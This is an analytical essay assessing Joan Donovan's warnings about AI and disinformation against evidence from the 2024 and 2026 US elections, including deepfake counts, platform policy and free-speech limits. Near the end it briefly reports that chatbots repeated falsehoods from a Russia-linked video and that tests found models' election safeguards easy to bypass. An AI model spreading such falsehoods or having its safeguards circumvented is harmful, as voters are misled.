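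Platforms have mostly moved away from what Donovan asked for. In January 2025 Meta announced it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Fact-checkers in that programme had labelled some of the fake pictures of Trump's arrest. Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker* records that YouTube decided in September 2025 to readmit creators it had banned for breaking its rules on COVID and elections. Just Security's *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do* cites a February 2026 report by the Center for Democracy & Technology describing substantial cuts to trust and safety work at the major platforms.

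Donovan regretted that researchers had lost access to data, and they have not regained it. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to see what was spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open only to researchers whose applications are approved. Tech Policy Press called the platforms' policies on election content "nearly impossible to follow" in *Tracking Social Media Platforms’ Fluctuating Approaches to US Elections*.

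No major platform has rebuilt its feed around anything like TALK. The nearest thing has come from companies that make chatbots, which Donovan thought had no relationship to the truth. Bernard reports that OpenAI took voting and registration information from the nonprofit Democracy Works for the 2026 midterms, and that Anthropic showed users a banner pointing to the same organisation. This helps people find out how to register, but it does not help local news.

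State legislatures have been more active than Congress. By April 2026 more than two dozen states had laws on political deepfakes around elections, according to The American Prospect, but most only require a disclosure. A campaign that wants to avoid a fine may comply, but someone who hides his identity and uses another person's phone number, as Kramer did, is unlikely to add a label.

### Free speech

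Donovan's proposed board would face a First Amendment challenge, because the amendment protects much false speech, especially about politics. Someone would have to decide what counts as disinformation, and a board with the power to punish it could punish unpopular opinions or jokes. A similar conflict arose in October 2024, when a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued. Donovan told Marketplace that impersonating a candidate is illegal and can be disastrous "even if it's just a prank", but if all such impersonation were illegal, many comedians would be breaking the law.

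The best reply is to punish a narrower range of speech. The Brennan Center argues that deepfakes meant to keep people from voting would probably get less constitutional protection than those that damage a candidate's reputation. Election dates and voting rules are also matters of record, so a court can judge false statements about them without taking a political side. Proving a case can still be difficult. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey, who had spread fake advertisements telling Clinton supporters that they could vote from home, but an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025 for lack of evidence that he had joined a conspiracy.

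The caller ID law avoids much of the problem. To fine Kramer, the FCC had to show that he knowingly displayed someone else's number in order to defraud or cause harm, and a violation doesn't depend on what the caller says. Legislators could write similar rules against false identities on social media without anyone having to judge whether a post is true. A board that penalised disinformation in general would be much harder to defend, and Donovan hasn't explained how hers would tell a lie from a mistake or a joke.

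## What the elections of 2024 and 2026 showed

Before the 2024 vote, Donovan joined Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights organisation WITNESS, on an online Hacks/Hackers panel titled *Is the first AI election an opportunity or nightmare for democracy?* Many people expected AI to harm democracy. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum had ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Journalists and researchers therefore kept lists of AI fakes during the year's elections, and these lists are the best record of how people used the technology.

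### Counting the deepfakes of 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They judged whether each case was meant to deceive and, for those that were, estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

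They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For instance, a Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages at campaign events and openly used a clone of his voice to read them out. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 attempts to mislead people about politics. None of the deceptive items would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

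The fake Biden robocall fits this finding quite well. Kramer paid $150 for the recording, and a human impersonator might not have charged much more. But someone who clones a voice on his own doesn't need an accomplice, who could refuse the job or talk about it later, as Kramer's magician did.

Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the News Literacy Project, which found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of falsehoods about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1. These counts support Paris and Donovan's 2019 claim that simple methods pose the wider threat, and are some of the best evidence for any of Donovan's claims about elections.

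These counts are weaker evidence about harm. A database like WIRED's contains what reporters noticed, so it probably misses fakes in private messages and in small local races. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes over a somewhat longer period. Kapoor and Narayanan sorted cases by intent, so a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong registration deadline counts as non-deceptive, even if the voter then can't vote. No list of fakes can show how many people believed them.

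### Why the effects were probably small

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the wider research in *Don't Panic Yet* (July 2025), also for the Knight Institute, and are sceptical that AI has had much effect on elections. People have limited attention, so more false material doesn't mean they see more of it. Better-looking fakes add little when people already share crude ones that suit their views. Messages tailored to each voter need good data and often do only slightly better than one good message for everyone. Above all, it is hard to change people's minds about candidates in a national election, whether a person or AI writes the message.

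Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that people look for stories that fit what they already believe, so extra false stories mostly compete for the same partisan readers. They add that this argument applies best to close, polarised races in which the main parties can reach voters about equally well.

The argument from demand works less well for lies about how to vote. Someone who wants to know when the polls close will take an answer from whoever seems to have one, whether or not it fits their politics, and the lie can work without changing their mind about a candidate. In AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI*, Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics, describes such tricks from recent elections, including false voting dates and an invitation to vote by text message.

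Evidence also suggests that chatbots can persuade people better than older campaign methods. About two months before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Their paper, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), reports that the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The participants had agreed to the conversation, though, and a campaign would first have to get undecided voters to start one.

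AI probably had little effect on the result in 2024, but nobody can check by rerunning the election without AI. An effect too small for a survey to detect could still decide a very close race.

### Donovan's reading of 2024

After the 2024 election, the free-expression group PEN America asked Donovan what role disinformation had played in it. She didn't mention AI in her answer. She said the year's biggest disinformation campaign was the claim that migrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating cats and dogs, which began a few days before Trump repeated it in his debate with Harris. She called it "a classic form of disinformation", in which someone in power blames society's problems on people without power or access to the media. She added that JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had to some degree acknowledged that the narrative mattered more than the events.

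PolitiFact named the same claim its Lie of the Year. Neither choice was based on a measurement, but about 67 million people watched the debate on television, while Kramer's contractor recorded 9,581 calls. The claim also did harm unrelated to votes. Dozens of bomb threats followed in Springfield, forcing schools and public buildings to close.

AI played a small and rather odd part. Trump's supporters shared AI-generated pictures of him carrying cats and ducks to safety, and the Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee posted one. Hardly anyone could have mistaken them for evidence. Like the pictures of children with cats in Gaza that Donovan had noticed, they served as cues for how to feel about a story.

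The rumour itself had started with a post in a local Facebook group by a woman passing on a neighbour's story. This is a problem for Donovan's hope that software might find news in such groups, because "local knowledge" can be false. But her plan included a reporter who would interview the person who posted, which would probably have ended the story.

In the PEN America interview, Donovan described a longer change. In 2016, she said, people worried about anonymous accounts and about teenagers in Macedonia paid to post false stories. By 2020 the platforms were closing fake accounts and breaking up bot networks. Trump and his allies then said under their own names that the election would be unfair, and later that it had been stolen. Donovan had studied the court documents of people who entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and found that many went because Trump told them to.

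Donovan is right that much of the most consequential lying now happens in public. But the Iranian and Chinese campaigns of 2026 show that hidden accounts are still in use, so open lying has probably added to covert lying rather than replaced it.

Donovan has not withdrawn her earlier warnings, and a general question about disinformation didn't require her to discuss AI. Still, the interview is hard to reconcile with her claim in January 2024 that deepfake robocalls make it "virtually impossible to tell facts from fakes". Reporters could quickly tell that the Springfield claim had no good evidence, because city officials said so. It kept spreading because a presidential candidate kept repeating it, and better tools for detecting fakes would have made no difference. The episode fits better with Paris and Donovan's 2019 argument that what people accept as true depends partly on who has power.

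Her 2025 journal article, *A short history of misinformation-at-scale and efforts to mitigate it*, mainly covers 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Donovan argues that falsehoods reach huge audiences when well-connected politicians, journalists and celebrities amplify them, and that the design of platforms that depend on advertising and engagement helps this happen. She lists fourteen methods of moderating content, nine of which limit a post's reach without removing it. Limiting a post on one platform can fail. When Twitter labelled Trump's tweets, they got less engagement there but more on other platforms.

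In the article she recommends pressure from advertisers, coalitions of civil society groups, "pre-bunking" (warning people about a falsehood before they meet it), and "strategic silence" (journalists avoiding giving a falsehood more publicity). These remedies would apply to AI fakes as much as to other falsehoods, but strategic silence is nearly useless against a claim a candidate makes in a televised debate.

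### Can propaganda matter without changing votes?

A common reply to the studies that found small effects is that propaganda can do damage without changing votes. Springfield is a good example, as are the threats against election officials. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that these officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, and that AI is part of the problem.

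The case is less clear for Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the stories about Zelenskyy's extravagance. Counts by Warren and Linvill of Clemson University show that the campaign could get attention on X, but not what that attention replaced, if anything, because people may have written those posts in addition to their usual ones.

The campaign could still have mattered if it reached the right people. Members of Congress repeated the story about the yachts while Congress was debating aid to Ukraine, and a few legislators can matter more than thousands of ordinary readers. But this is weak evidence that the story changed their minds, since the members who repeated it may well have opposed the aid already.

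Storm-1516 also shows how little a campaign may depend on AI. In 2024 Microsoft attributed to it a video in which a woman falsely said that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. The video was one of the group's best-known stories about the election, and the operators hired an actor to play the woman even though they had AI tools by then.

### The liar's dividend

In August 2024 thousands of people met Harris's plane in Detroit, and reporters filmed them from several angles. Trump then wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that nobody had been there and that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd.

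This was an attempt to exploit the liar's dividend. People only need to know that a fake was possible for the excuse to work, so every convincing warning about deepfakes makes it a little more believable. Claire Wardle, a misinformation researcher at Cornell University, told AARP she worries that a politician caught on an open microphone can now say, "That wasn't me."

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether the excuse works, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal about a politician, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had only read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was common, however, and people may trust video less now.

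The excuse is also less useful when many people were present. Trump's claim about the crowd was easy to refute because many people had made independent recordings. A single recording from a private meeting would be much easier to deny.

In the AARP article, first published in April 2024 and updated for the 2026 midterms, Donovan asks how people know that *Independence Day* is a film and not news of an alien invasion. Her answer is that they know how the world works. She suggests that if something seems "too scandalous, too outrageous or too novel", voters should look for other sources and see whether reputable news organisations are reporting it.

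The second half of this advice is good, because independent reports can confirm a genuine recording as well as expose a fake. The first half is weaker, because real scandals are outrageous too. A voter who becomes suspicious of one but never looks for another source has reacted as a lying politician would want. Donovan's statement that facts and fakes are almost impossible to tell apart makes this more likely. Simon and Altay warn in *Don't Panic Yet* that alarmist talk about AI and elections could reduce people's trust and their satisfaction with democracy.

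### The 2026 midterms

By 2026, campaigners were openly using deepfakes of their opponents. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. According to AARP, a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity published a deepfake of him in a dress like the one Julie Andrews wore in *The Sound of Music*, singing a version of "My Favorite Things" rewritten to mock his views on transgender rights. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee also put an AI version of him in an advertisement.

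Probably few viewers thought Talarico really sang the song. The fake was closer to a cartoon than to a forged document, and the group behind it was known. A law against all realistic fakes of candidates would catch this kind first, although it is probably the least likely to mislead anyone.

A different video, which falsely accused Talarico of misconduct, appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. It was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the video was probably AI-generated. She argues that a chatbot can give such a story more credibility than any social media post.

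That seems plausible, because people often use a chatbot to check something they have seen elsewhere. It also exposes a gap in Donovan's advice to seek other sources. If the second source is a chatbot that got its answer from the first, the voter has checked nothing and may come away more confident. It is a separate question how many people asked about Talarico and whether any of them changed their vote. Democrats did so well across the country that one video's effect on the results would be hard to detect.

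Chatbots did better with older falsehoods. Between February and August, the Brennan Center asked popular chatbots about common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and the chatbots consistently pushed back (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

The age of the lie may explain the difference. Journalists and courts have spent years refuting the story about rigged machines, so a chatbot has plenty of good material to use. When an accusation is a day old, a search may return little except the accusation. Researchers call this a "data void", and people who spread disinformation can fill one on purpose. This illustrates Donovan's point that predicting text does not by itself lead to the truth, since the chatbot depends on someone having already checked the claim.

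Chatbots also have trouble with local questions. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, told AARP that studies find chatbots better at explaining what a tariff is than at telling people where to vote. A wrong answer about where to vote is more likely to keep someone from voting than a wrong answer about trade policy.

Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Ahmed reports that the researchers were still finding significant flaws in the safeguards in October. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, likewise describe tests of six popular models whose election safeguards were easy to bypass. So one voter could use a chatbot to make a fake picture of a polling place, and another could show it to the same chatbot without learning it was fake. These results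 fairly strongly support Paris and Donovan's 2019 warning against relying on technology to settle what is real. However, the tests measured what the tools could do, not how often people used them to deceive voters.

AI had a more visible effect on the midterms as an issue. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. A CBS poll found that large majorities opposed having a data centre built nearby, and that these voters leaned towards the Democrats.

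Donovan's work had moved in this direction by then. Her Critical Internet Studies Institute now focuses on surveillance and on "networked incitement", the use of social media to organise political violence through disinformation and harassment. In September 2026 it published a briefing on the movement against data centres, covering its main groups and influencers and the conspiracy theories circulating among them.
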